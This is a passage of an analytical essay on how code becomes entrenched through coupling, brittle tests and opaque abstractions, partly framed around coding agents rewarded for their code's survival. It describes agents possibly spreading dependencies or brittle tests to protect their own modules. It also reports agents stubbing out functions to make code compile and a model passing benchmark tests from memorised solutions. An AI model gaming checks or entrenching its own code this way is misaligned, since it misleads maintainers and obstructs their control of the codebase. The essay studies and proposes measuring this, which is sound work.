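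A module with many callers takes more work to replace because there are more callers to edit and because, by Hyrum's law, the replacement has to reproduce more of the module's accidental behaviour. Suppose each caller independently has a 5% chance of relying on a given accidental behaviour. The chance that at least one of *n* callers relies on it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 10% for two callers, 19% for four and 92% for fifty. The import graph shows which code calls the module, but not which behaviour that code relies on.

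### Telling entrenchment from reuse

Programmers are supposed to reuse code, and a good shared library has a high fan-in, so high fan-in alone doesn't show that a module is hard to replace. A better test is whether the callers depend on a narrow, stable interface, so that somebody could change the module's internals or substitute a different module without editing the callers.

All six modules of the order service might call a logging library to record what they are doing, which would give it a higher fan-in than `pricing` ever had. But each caller only passes it a message and an urgency level, and gets nothing back, so a developer could write another library with the same few functions and swap it in. The main risk is Hyrum's law again, since someone's monitoring script may search the log for an exact phrase.

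`pricing` fails the test after the agent's changes. A second implementation would have to format dates, retry network requests, supply the `Price` type, work with the internals of `orders` and list the most expensive item first. Little of this has to do with calculating prices.

A developer could repair this without much difficulty by moving the helpers to a new module called `common` and having `orders` pass a customer's past purchases to `pricing`, so that `pricing` no longer imports `orders`. `reports` and `notify` would still share the helpers. The fan-in of `pricing` would return to 2, and propagation cost would return to 15/49, or 31%. Because the project can keep the reuse without the extra coupling, that coupling was never part of *f*, the effort that the function requires.

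Counting the functions in an interface is a poor substitute for the test. In Balakrishnan's imaginary database, adding one call to a clean interface ruled out most other storage engines. A module can also fail the test by accident, for example when a hurried programmer puts a date helper in whichever file is open.

### What coupling does to the cost of change

In his doctoral thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) ran regressions on eight releases of one company's product. He found that differences in architectural complexity, which depends largely on how files connect, could account for a 50% drop in productivity, a threefold increase in defect density and roughly a tenfold increase in staff turnover.

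These are associations, and the productivity figure needs particular care. DX's *The Cost of Architectural Complexity* notes that productivity here means activity, such as how much code developers write. Developers may write fewer lines in the heavily connected part of a system because the connections slow them down, because the problems there are harder, or because they work more carefully.

Small experiments with coding agents isolate the effect somewhat better. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex a tightly coupled migration, in which changes in different places had to agree with one another. A single agent succeeded in all three attempts, but several agents dividing the work succeeded in only two of six. On a set of independent fixes of similar size, each arrangement succeeded in all three of its attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain a lot of the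 difference, but the result suggests that a team replacing heavily coupled code can't easily split the job between people, a difficulty that a count of callers wouldn't show.

Shared code is also easy to break without noticing. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) had agents build whole repositories and traced why working features broke. Often an agent had edited code that every input passes through, usually to add an error check, and the check rejected valid inputs for other features. In runs with several agents, this explained 15 of the 22 failures whose cause was clear. In 14 of those 15 cases, the agent had tested its edit, but none of its tests used an input that the new check rejected. A developer who rewrites `pricing` for `billing` could break `notify` in the same way.

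None of this proves that heavily coupled code lasts longer. Baldwin and colleagues describe an argument by Murmann and Frenken that designs stay the same for long periods when changing them would force changes throughout a system. But they also cite studies in which more heavily coupled components changed more often and had more defects. Both can be true. People may keep making small edits to a central module because they are afraid to replace it.

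If a survival reward counts unmodified lines, small edits reduce it, and making more code depend on a module could lose the agent more reward than it gains. If the reward depends on whether the module is still there, spreading dependencies looks more useful to the agent. Rahman and colleagues measured survival line by line, so their data would not show a module that people constantly patch but never replace.

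### Whether agents connect code or copy it

Most of the published evidence shows agents writing new versions of existing code, which looks like the opposite of this tactic because nothing new comes to depend on the old versions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests in crewAI, an open-source Python project. Software compared each new function with every existing one and scored how similar their meanings were. Each pull request's score was that of its closest match. The average was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's, a large gap. However, a high score doesn't prove that a function is redundant, and the comparison covers only one repository.

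*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that tested eight combinations of model and harness on 75 chains of five programming tasks, in which each task built on the agent's own earlier work. A reference solution for each task identified the existing functions worth calling. By the fifth task, agents in 50.8% of the chains had rewritten the logic of at least one such function instead of calling it, while the share of tests their code passed had barely changed.

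At first sight, the results also suggest that agents favour their own code. Every combination reused its own earlier functions more often (67% to 86% of the time) than functions that came with the repository (49% to 76%). But the prompts listed the agent's functions and encouraged it to reuse them, and never named the repository's. For one combination, Qwen3.7-plus in the OpenCode harness, Ma and colleagues removed the list:

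| What the prompt contained | Reuse of the agent's own functions | Reuse of the repository's functions |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the agent's earlier functions, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 50.5% |
| Nothing about earlier work | 30.0% | 58.9% |

The apparent preference reverses without the list. Each task also began in a fresh session, so the agent did not remember writing the functions. The experiment therefore gives no sign that agents are attached to their own work.

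It does show how a similar pattern could arise without any attachment. If an agent keeps notes on the functions it has written, and later sessions begin by reading those notes, they will probably call those functions more and explore the rest of the repository less. The fan-in of the agent's modules would then rise because the notes make them easier to find. Encouraging reuse may matter as much as listing the functions. When Ma and colleagues supplied the full source code of the earlier work without encouraging reuse, the agent called only 29.2% of its own functions.

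There is less evidence that agents connect modules too much. Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, coined the term "hallucinated coupling" for a class that works correctly but imports something the project's design forbids. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 806 repositories that adopted Cursor. That study found 30% more warnings from automatic code checkers and 41% more complexity, but neither figure measures dependencies between modules.

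The structure that agents produce also varies with the model and the prompt. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* found that, in its longer runs, a single agent wrote one file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which was closer to how the original projects divided their code. According to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), earlier work by Konrad and colleagues showed that changing only the wording of a prompt can produce structurally different systems for the same task. A finding about coupling in one agent's code may therefore not hold for a different model or prompt.

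The duplication results are good evidence that today's agents don't routinely make projects depend on their modules, but weaker evidence that agents leave code easy to replace. Suppose the agent writes separate copies of a function for displaying money in `billing`, `reports` and `notify`, instead of sharing one. The import graph looks cleaner and the fan-in of `pricing` stays low. But the developer who wants whole cents has to find three copies that don't refer to `pricing`, and if she misses the one in `notify`, customers get emails with the wrong totals.

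Copies make the decision to store money as decimal fractions harder to reverse, but they do little to keep `pricing` itself in place, and a developer can delete any one of the three without affecting the other two. An agent rewarded for the survival of a particular module would gain more by having other code call that module than by making copies.

A variation on the experiment by Ma and colleagues could look for this directly. Researchers would train two versions of a model, one with a survival reward and one without, and give both tasks for which the repository and the agent's own earlier work each contain a suitable function. The prompt would list both functions in the same way and identify which one the agent wrote. If the version trained with the survival reward chose its own function more often than the other version did, that would be evidence that the reward teaches an agent to spread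 dependencies on its own code.

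## Tests that fail when correct code is rewritten

Tests depend on a module too, and a module often has more tests than callers. The developer who wants whole cents may find that four modules use `pricing` and forty tests check it. Good tests help her replace it, because she learns at once if the new version charges a wrong amount. But an agent that writes many brittle tests, which fail even when the new code is correct, adds to *x*, the unnecessary part of the replacement effort.

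### What makes a test brittle

Brittle tests fail after harmless changes to the code. The unit-testing chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* gives the example of a programmer called Mary, who adds a small feature in a couple of dozen lines and then spends the rest of the day going through failed tests. Her change contains no bug, but the tests relied on assumptions about the code's internal structure that are no longer true. The chapter's ideal is a test that programmers have to edit only when the system's requirements change, not when they refactor the code, fix a bug or add a feature.

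Whether a test is brittle depends largely on whether it calls a module's public interface, the functions that other code is meant to use, or its private methods, which are internal steps. Google's example is a payment processor that checks the sender's balance and stores each transfer as text, such as "me,you,100". A naive test calls the internal balance check and reads the stored text, so it breaks if somebody renames the check or changes the storage format. A better test uses the public function to send 100 from an account holding 150 to one holding 20, then checks that the balances are 50 and 120. If that test fails, real transfers are probably broken too.

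What the test checks afterwards also matters. Suppose some code creates a user and saves the record in a database. A test can check the resulting state by looking the user up, or it can check calls by replacing the database with a mock (a stand-in object that records how the code uses it) and confirming that the code called the function `put`. The test that checks calls passes even if a bug deletes the record straight after saving it. It also fails if somebody rewrites the code to save an equivalent record through a slightly different function.

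Trenk and Bly write in *Test Doubles*, another chapter of the book, that some Google engineers jokingly call tests that check too many calls "change-detector tests". In *Change-Detector Tests Considered Harmful*, Eagle (2015) describes a function that passes a piece of work to one component and then to another. Its test confirms only that the two calls happened in that order, so it repeats the code without checking the result. Google's engineers voted the piece among the best of its series for 2014 (Google Testing Blog, 2015).

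A reader replied to Eagle that in a system built from many services, checking calls seems the fastest way to gain confidence in the code. Another reader answered that somebody could completely change the first component and break the function while the test still passed. Trenk and Bly accept testing calls whose number or order affects the outcome. For example, if a cache is supposed to reduce database reads, a test may reasonably check that the code reads the database no more than once. They advise against mocking simple values, such as amounts of money.

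Programmers write brittle tests for ordinary reasons. Google notes that it is often much easier to test the code you have just written than to work out how it affects the whole system. Mocks make testing that code even easier. Trenk and Bly recall that when mocking frameworks first arrived at Google, engineers used them everywhere, and it took several years and countless tests to recognise that these tests needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs.

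### Four tests of the pricing module

Suppose an order has two lines, one for two items at 1.50 each and one for a single item at 0.25. The old `pricing` multiplies price by quantity for each line, rounds the result with a private helper and adds the lines to get 3.25. The whole-cents rewrite calculates 2 × 150 + 1 × 25 = 325 and converts this to 3.25 before returning it, so callers get the same result. It doesn't need the helper, because multiplying whole cents by whole quantities always gives whole cents.

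The rewrite passes one of the agent's tests, which asserts that the total is 3.25, but fails another, which asserts that the code called the rounding helper twice. Suppose instead that the rewrite had a bug and ignored quantities, but called the helper once for each of the two lines. The total would be 1.75, so the test of the total would correctly fail, but the test of the helper would pass.

A rewrite that returned 325 instead of 3.25 would also fail the test of the total. That doesn't make the test brittle, since the failure would be useful because existing callers would misread the new format.

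Snapshot tests are another common source of false alarms. The first time such a test runs, a tool saves the program's whole output, and later runs fail if the output differs in any way. Suppose the agent saves the receipt for one envelope and two labels at 0.10 each. The old code adds 0.1 and 0.2 and prints a total of 0.30000000000000004, which goes into the saved copy. A rewrite that correctly prints 0.30 then fails the test. One command usually replaces the saved copy, which makes the test easy to repair but also tempts developers to accept new output without reading it.

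A test for the exact wording of an error message can be just as strict. If the old code rejects a quantity of −1 with "quantity must be a positive decimal" and the new code rejects it with "quantity must be positive", a test of the full message fails, while a test that only checks that the order is rejected would pass. The exact wording is worth testing only if something depends on it, for example if `api` uses the message to select what to show the shopper.

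| What the test checks | Correct whole-cents rewrite | Version that ignores quantities |
|---|---|---|
| The total is 3.25 | Passes | Fails |
| The code called the rounding helper twice | Fails | Passes |
| The receipt matches the saved copy exactly | Fails | Fails |
| The error message has the exact old wording | Fails | Passes |

Only the test of the total gives the right answer both times. The test of the helper is wrong both times, so adding more tests like it would make `pricing` harder to replace without making it safer.

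### How failing tests protect old code

Automated test results appear beside a pull request as passes and failures. A failure looks like a bug in the competing change, whatever its cause. If the developer rewrites or deletes the failed test, the reviewer has good reason to be suspicious, because someone hiding a bug would also edit the tests.

Bender writes in *Testing Overview* that brittle tests "can actually resist change", and that over time the friction can make a team reluctant to do needed refactoring. He counts the misuse of mocks among the worst causes of brittle tests.

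It may be especially hard to work out what an old test was for. Google observes that a programmer can usually discover the purpose of unclear production code by looking at what calls it and what breaks without it. Nothing visibly breaks when somebody removes a test. If the test's author has left, or was an agent whose session ended a year ago, there may be no way to learn whether the test guards against a real problem.

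Suppose replacing `pricing` takes four days and the benefit is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 days of work. If the team replaces the module only when the benefit exceeds the work, there is a 40% chance they will keep it. If forty brittle tests each take half an hour to diagnose, repair and justify, they add 20 hours, or two and a half working days, and that chance rises to 65%. A coding agent could edit all forty tests in minutes, but somebody would still have to judge whether each edit was right.

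False alarms can also hide a real bug. If one of the forty-one failures comes from a bug in the rewrite, a developer who has just corrected thirty wrong tests may change that test too and leave the bug in place. Brittle tests therefore make a rewrite more dangerous as well as slower, and a cautious maintainer may be right to refuse it.

This protection has limits. Google says that in the worst case engineers delete obscure tests they can't fix, and Bender reports that some engineers skip slow or unreliable tests when submitting changes. A team that owns the code can also delete or skip brittle tests, but an outside contributor to an open-source project usually can't, so brittle tests are probably a bigger obstacle for her.

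A survival reward might not favour brittle tests if it counted lines of test code. Say `pricing` has 300 lines of code and 200 lines of tests. With brittle tests, the code and tests survive together 65% of the time and are otherwise both lost, so an average of 325 lines survive. With robust tests, the code survives only 40% of the time, but all 200 lines of tests remain useful after a rewrite, so the average is 320. Making the tests brittle gains the agent only 5 lines on average, and if there were 300 lines of tests, it would lose 30 (390 against 420). The incentive to write brittle tests is much stronger if the reward counts only the code that the tests protect.

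### Characterisation tests

Before refactoring code they don't fully understand, programmers sometimes write tests that check for its existing behaviour, including its oddities. These characterisation tests can look exactly like snapshot tests, but they make a rewrite easier.

Before rewriting `pricing`, the developer might run it on a thousand past orders and save the totals. She then runs the new version on the same orders and finds that twelve totals differ. Perhaps eleven differ because of rounding errors in the old code, and the twelfth because she misunderstood how a discount works. Without the saved totals, she might have learned of her mistake from a customer. Larger sets of tests that check only a program's external behavior can let programmers port the whole program to another language.

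This differs from entrenchment mainly in what the tests check. The developer's tests record totals that customers pay, so each difference is worth investigating, whereas the number of calls to a private helper matters to nobody outside the module. It also helps if the author says that the tests record the code's current behavior, right or wrong, and when they may be deleted. Without that explanation, a file of a thousand totals is just a large snapshot test six months after the refactoring, and the next developer may mistake every old rounding error in it for a requirement.

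An agent could therefore write the same file for either purpose. The innocent explanation is more likely if the agent adds the tests just before a refactoring and removes or relabels them afterwards. If it adds them to new code that nobody plans to refactor, calling them "characterisation tests" does little to justify them, because an author who has just written the code should know what it is meant to do.

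### The share of tests that fail on a correct rewrite

The most direct way to measure brittleness is to rewrite the code without changing its behaviour and count the tests that fail:

rewrite-failure share = tests that fail on the rewrite / tests that passed on the old code.

For the four tests of `pricing`, it is 3/4, or 75%. An ideal set of tests would score zero.

Someone first has to decide what counts as the same behaviour, which is difficult because callers may depend on any observable behaviour, documented or not (Hyrum's law). A practical rule is to preserve documented behaviour and anything else existing callers use, and to check this without the tests under examination, for instance by replaying past orders. Several different rewrites are better than one, because a single rewrite might happen to keep the helper that the tests check for.

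Some edits to tests shouldn't count as failures. If the new `pricing` requires a currency when it starts, each test must supply one. The Google Testing Blog (2013) likewise says that a test's setup may have to change with the code, but the test itself typically shouldn't if users see the same behaviour. One person could make the setup change once and then run the tests.

An agent could score zero on this share by writing empty tests, because a test that checks nothing passes every rewrite. Planting bugs in the code as well, and counting how many the tests catch, would expose this. Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is a poor substitute for that count. Bender points out that it records only that a line ran, and the test of the total and the test of the helper both run the same lines of `pricing`.

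Even a high share doesn't always mean a lot of work. If thirty tests import a function that the rewrite has renamed, all thirty fail, but one edit may repair them. If each test counts different calls, someone has to decide how to repair each one separately. Anyone estimating *x* should therefore time the repairs too.

### Mocks in agents' tests

The best evidence on agents so far concerns mocks. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. They identified 48,563 commits by agents from the names of authors and co-authors. Agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits.

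When agents did touch tests, they were more likely to add mocks:

| Comparison | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Test commits that add mocks | 3,934 of 11,035 (36%) | 40,966 of 158,326 (26%) |
| Median share in 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| Median share in 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |

The 36% is a share of the agents' test commits, though the abstract loosely describes it as a share of "commits made by coding agents". As a share of all the agents' commits, the figure is about 8%, compared with 3% for others.

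Some projects use mocks far more than others, so the comparisons within repositories are more informative than the overall one. The gap is smaller in these comparisons, and Hora and Robbes class it as small in the repositories where agents were most active and negligible in the rest.

Their method also counts more than the mocks that make tests brittle. It searches test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "dummy" or "fake". A fake is a simple working substitute, such as an in-memory database, and Trenk and Bly often recommend one when the real thing is too slow. A commit counts if it adds even one such name, so large commits are more likely to count than small ones, and the comparison doesn't adjust for size.

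Hora and Robbes also found that agents added less varied mocks than other contributors did. Among 496 repositories where agents had added mocks, 32% contained a fake added by an agent and 57% contained one added by someone else. The difference may be partly because the other contributors usually made more test commits per repository and so had more chances to add each type.

These results are consistent with agents writing more brittle tests than people do, but they don't measure brittleness. Hora and Robbes leave test quality to future work and don't infer a motive. They suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically. Google's engineers once wrote so many of these tests because they, too, found them easy to write. An agent that must get its tests to pass before it finishes has another reason to use mocks, because they never time out or require a password.

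Instructions may reduce mocking. The context file of one project, browser-use, has an instruction never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which seemed to break the rule. If a simple instruction can prevent most mocks, agents' tendency to add them is probably weak. But this is only one project, and there is no estimate of how often agents would have added mocks there without the instruction.

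### Human-written tests that reject correct code

People write tests with the same fault. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real fixes to open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its solution must then pass hidden tests from the pull request in which a person originally solved the problem. The benchmark thus checks whether one programmer's correct code passes another programmer's tests, much as happens when somebody replaces a module.

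OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the audited tasks (35.5%), brittle tests enforced particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other faults. The audited tasks were the ones that a strong model kept failing, so these rates are higher than they would be in a random sample. But even if none of the other 362 tasks had tests that were too narrow, the 49 would make up nearly a tenth of the benchmark.

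In one of the 49, the task was to make a tool called pyreverse read Python's type hints. The original programmer had added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description doesn't mention. A solution that does the same job in a function with any other name fails before any check runs. This was normal in the original pull request, where the programmer wrote the function and its tests together, and it became an obstacle only when somebody else tried to solve the problem differently.

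Reviewers did not catch all these faults by reading the tests carefully. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove them and had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, but at least 49 tasks with narrow tests got through. An over-specific test is probably hard to spot until a correct solution fails it, which is a reason to measure brittleness with rewrites. The audit recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later found faults, including overly strict tests, in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

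Models sometimes passed the narrow tests by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The developer who is replacing `pricing` can pass the old tests even more easily, because she can see them. She can keep the rounding helper, call it twice and ignore what it returns. Every test then passes, but the new code keeps a piece of the old design only to satisfy its test.

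## Abstractions that other people cannot follow

An abstraction lets programmers use code without knowing how it works inside. To use a sorting function, they only need to know that it puts a list in order. Abstractions usually make code easier to replace, because callers depend on fewer details, but an abstraction that hides the wrong details makes it harder. The developer who wants whole cents has to find out what `pricing` does before she can write something that does the same, and every layer that makes its behavior harder to understand adds to *x*.

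### What a module should hide

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives the standard account of what a module should hide. It compares two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, rotates the words of each line in every possible way and lists the results alphabetically. One design has a module for each step, such as reading, rotating and sorting. In the other, each module hides one design decision from the rest, such as how to store the lines. The finished programs might be identical when they run.

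Parnas then listed likely changes, such as no longer packing four characters into each unit of memory. That change would affect every module in the design based on steps, because they all use the stored lines directly, but only the module that stores the lines in the design based on decisions. Parnas called the principle behind the second design information hiding. The whole-cents rewrite is the same kind of change, and if no other module depended on how `pricing` stored money, only `pricing` would need editing.

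An interface can also reveal too much. Parnas found that the interface of his own rotation module specified an order for the results that no caller needed. He called this requirement a design error. It ruled out a simpler version that produced the results already sorted.

The computer scientist John Ousterhout gives programmers a way to judge how much an abstraction is worth in *Modular Design* (2018). He counts anything that other modules must know about a module as part of its interface, including informal matters such as its overall behaviour. A deep module does a lot behind a simple interface, while a shallow one hides so little that learning its interface saves hardly any effort.

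Suppose a piece of code takes *r* minutes to read, its interface takes *i* minutes to learn, and the reader still has to read the code with probability *p*. With the abstraction, the reader spends *i* + *pr* minutes on average, so it saves time only if *i* < (1 − *p*)*r*. A deep module with *r* = 60 and *i* = 10 saves time as long as *p* is below 83%, while a shallow one with *r* = 10 and *i* = 8 saves time only if *p* is below 20%.

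An opaque abstraction has a *p* close to 1 because it hides details that a maintainer needs and exposes unnecessary ones. In `pricing`, it might hide whether the discount comes before or after rounding, while requiring every caller to pass a "resolution mode" that never varies.

### Common forms

The simplest abstraction that is hard to follow is a chain of thin wrappers. For example, `get_price` might call `fetch_price`, which calls `resolve_price`, which does the calculation. Stanford's *CS 190 Lecture Notes* list such "pass-through methods" among the red flags of bad design. One wrapper may be sensible if the project expects to change suppliers. When there are several, the reader has to open each one to confirm that it only passes the call on.

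An in-house framework can hide more, because it controls when the programmer's code runs. For example, it might automatically run any function whose name begins with `adjust_` on every order. If nobody has written this convention down, a developer who searches for callers of `adjust_loyalty` finds none and may delete it as dead code. Public frameworks have conventions like this too, but their manuals document them and many programmers already know them.

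The agent might also invent a small language for discounts, in which `L10:*0.9` means 10% off for customers with more than ten past orders. This is useful if the sales staff write the rules, but if only programmers edit them, the programmers have to learn another language that nobody outside the project can help them with.

Code that generates other code makes it harder to find where to fix a bug. A developer might trace a customer's wrong total to a function called `total_eur`, then search the repository and not find it, because a template generates one such function for each currency. If she finds the generated copy and fixes that, the next build overwrites her fix. Generating code makes sense when there are two hundred nearly identical functions, but it is much harder to justify when there are three.

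Finally, a setting far from the code can control what the code does. In a written debate (September 2024 to February 2025) with Robert Martin, the author of *Clean Code*, Ousterhout describes the worst case as crucial information in distant code that the developer has never heard of.

### Finding the discount

In a simple version of the order service, `orders` calls `pricing.total(lines, past_purchases)`. A developer who wants to know where the discount comes from opens two files. She sees the call in `orders`, then finds the line in `pricing` that takes 10% off.

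Suppose the agent instead turns `pricing` into a folder of files built around a `PriceContext` object, through which every amount must pass.

| File she opens | What she learns |
|---|---|
| `orders` | It calls `PriceContext.for_customer(c).resolve(lines)` |
| `price_context` | `resolve` runs a list of stages but doesn't name them |
| `stage_registry` | The list comes from a settings file |
| `settings` | The stages are `normalise`, `adjust` and `finalise` |
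| `adjust` | This stage applies rules from another file |
| `rules` | One rule is `L10:*0.9` |
| `rule_parser` | The rule takes 10% off for customers with more than ten past orders |

After seven files, she still doesn't know when the rounding happens. The eighth, `finalise`, shows that it comes after the discount. This matters when a loyal customer buys three labels at 0.35 each. Taking 10% off the total of 1.05 gives 0.945, which rounds to 0.95. Taking 10% off each label gives 0.315, which rounds to 0.32, and three of those cost 0.96. A rewrite that gets the order wrong charges some customers a cent too much.

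She would find nothing by searching the code for "discount", because the agent called it an adjustment. A clearer name would let her find the rule within seconds, but not the rounding.

`PriceContext` also divides the work by steps, which is the design Parnas argued against. Ousterhout (2012), in *Software Design Philosophy*, calls grouping code by when it runs the biggest mistake people make in designing classes. Here all the stages share one representation of money, so the whole-cents change affects each of them. Every amount also has to pass through the object, so `billing` and `reports` now depend on it even when they only add two numbers.

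### Separating opacity from necessary complexity

Some code is hard to follow because the problem it solves is hard. If the shop sells in thirty countries, `pricing` has to apply thirty sets of tax rules, and the effort of learning them is part of *f*. To distinguish this difficulty from unnecessary complexity, a reviewer can ask whether a simpler design would behave the same way, and whether a competent newcomer could predict what the code does from its interface.

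`PriceContext` fails both tests, since the two-file version charges the same prices and nothing about `resolve` suggests a discount. A database engine passes both. Its internals are far more complicated than `PriceContext`, but people can predict the result of a query without having seen them, and nobody knows how to do the same job in a page of code. Code can also pass one test and fail the other. Four wrappers with clear names are wasteful but predictable, while code that calculates tax may surprise a newcomer even in the simplest possible design.

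"The same behaviour" has to include what the project actually needs. If the sales staff change the rules every week without a programmer, the two-file version can't replace `PriceContext`, because it doesn't let them do that. A feature that somebody might want one day is a weaker reason to keep `PriceContext`.

Programmers disagree about how far a newcomer can trust an interface. Martin defends very short functions because a reader who trusts their names needn't read their code. His example is a loop that pays each employee if `shouldPayToday` is true, which is clearer than the same loop with the details written out. Ousterhout replies that this works only when the functions are independent. He points to a prime-number program in Martin's book, where the name `isMultipleOfNthPrimeFactor` suggests a function that only returns yes or no. But it also changes a stored list by calling another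 function, and its results are right only if the numbers it checks never decrease. After Ousterhout pointed out this side effect, Martin conceded that he didn't like it.

Martin also said that he struggled with the names and structure of this program when he returned to it after eighteen years, so an author can unintentionally write code that he later finds hard to follow. But he reported just as much trouble with Ousterhout's rewrite. Some of the difficulty lay in the algorithm, and one reader's struggle is not enough to show that an abstraction is opaque.

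A fairer trial would ask several programmers to predict the totals for ten sample orders, using the interface of `pricing` and that of the simpler design. If they got nine right with the simpler design and four with `PriceContext`, the difference would come from the abstraction, because the prices are the same.

### How indirection affects human readers

Even one extra function can help or hinder a reader. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners as they worked out what eight short programs would print. Each program had two versions, one with all its logic in a single block and one with part of it moved into a separate, well-named function. Every participant saw four programs in each version.

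For two programs, the separate function cut the time participants spent on the relevant lines by 70% to 79%. For three others, it increased that time by about 108% to 167%, and participants' eyes jumped back to earlier code two to three times as often. It helped readers when the logic was harder, such as calculating a factorial or finding the highest grade, and hindered them when it was trivial, such as calculating the area of a square. This fits the idea of deep and shallow modules, since a function that hides a single multiplication saves the reader almost no work.

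Readers may not notice when an abstraction makes code harder to follow. Da Costa and colleagues surveyed another 58 beginners, many of whom preferred the version with the separate function, and these preferences didn't always match how people had performed. If experienced maintainers are similar, they may approve a layer because it looks tidy, even though it slows them down. However, the participants were beginners, who make less use of names than experts do, and the programs had only one level of indirection, so the results don't support conclusions about code that spans seven files.

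### How structure affects coding agents

Awkward code seems to hinder agents less than it hinders people. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in cleanliness. They judged cleanliness mainly by warnings from the code checker SonarQube. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times per version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so readers might have expected them to find a bigger advantage for clean code.

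Two of the tasks show how much the kind of abstraction matters. In BCEL, a Java library, the clean-up replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In Genie, a system that launches computing jobs, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic without changing it, and the agent read 8% more tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of about 10% on one task may be noise, so the Genie result is only an illustration. It is still the closer parallel to `PriceContext`, which adds structure around a calculation without simplifying it.

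Code that is hard to follow may hinder weaker models more than stronger ones. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) had language models refactor code and then ran the tests. All five medium-sized models broke code less often when a metric called CodeHealth had rated it healthy. Qwen's changes passed the tests 81% of the time on healthy code and 72% on unhealthy code. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 87% and 84%, a gap that chance could explain.

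*Does Working with Bad Code Make Agents Worse?* describes an informal trial of older agents in which Gilboy, whose company sells code reviews, repeatedly made the starting code of nine tasks worse. The agents succeeded 82% of the time when no function was very complex and 56% of the time otherwise. He also had the impression that agents struggled when a project had an unexpected layout, but he didn't measure this.

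Of these experiments, Gilboy's comes closest to testing code designed to be hard to follow, but it was small and informal. Trivedi and Schmitt made their messy versions resemble the work of a team without code review, and their agents added features instead of replacing modules. Still, the results suggest that a capable agent usually gets through confusing code with some extra reading, so opaque abstractions would deter people more than agents.

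There is also little sign that agents produce too many abstractions, and results from one benchmark point more toward too few. Trivedi and Schmitt describe *SlopCodeBench*, in which agents repeatedly extended their own earlier code. The code became more verbose and less structured, and ended up 2.3 times as long as comparable code that people maintained.

### Replacing code without understanding it

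If agents can cope with confusing code, they may not need to understand it. The developer could tell one to replace `pricing` and rely on tests to check the result, so opaque abstractions would not make the code any harder to replace.

The best support for this comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and went from the first line to the merge in 11 days in May 2026. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At the same rate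 per line, replacing a 300-line `pricing` module would cost less than $100.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But the result is in use. Willison (2026) searched the released Claude Code program, which includes Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

Writing the new code took little of the time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated all the files in about two days, but nothing worked at that point. Sumner found circular dependencies the trickiest problem, and untangling them revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Most of the remaining time went on making the program pass its tests.

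Those tests made the port possible. They are written in TypeScript and check Bun from the outside, so the same tests could be run on both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents could see from the failures exactly what was still wrong, and within two days of the first full run the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The tests also guarded against cheating. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents at first replaced troublesome functions with empty stubs, which compile but fail any test that needs their results. He merged the port only once every test passed on all six platforms, and says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

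If the tests had checked Bun's internal Zig functions, most would have been useless for the Rust version. Similarly, if a module has forty tests of its private helpers, most would be useless for a rewrite of that module.

### Why a port isn't enough

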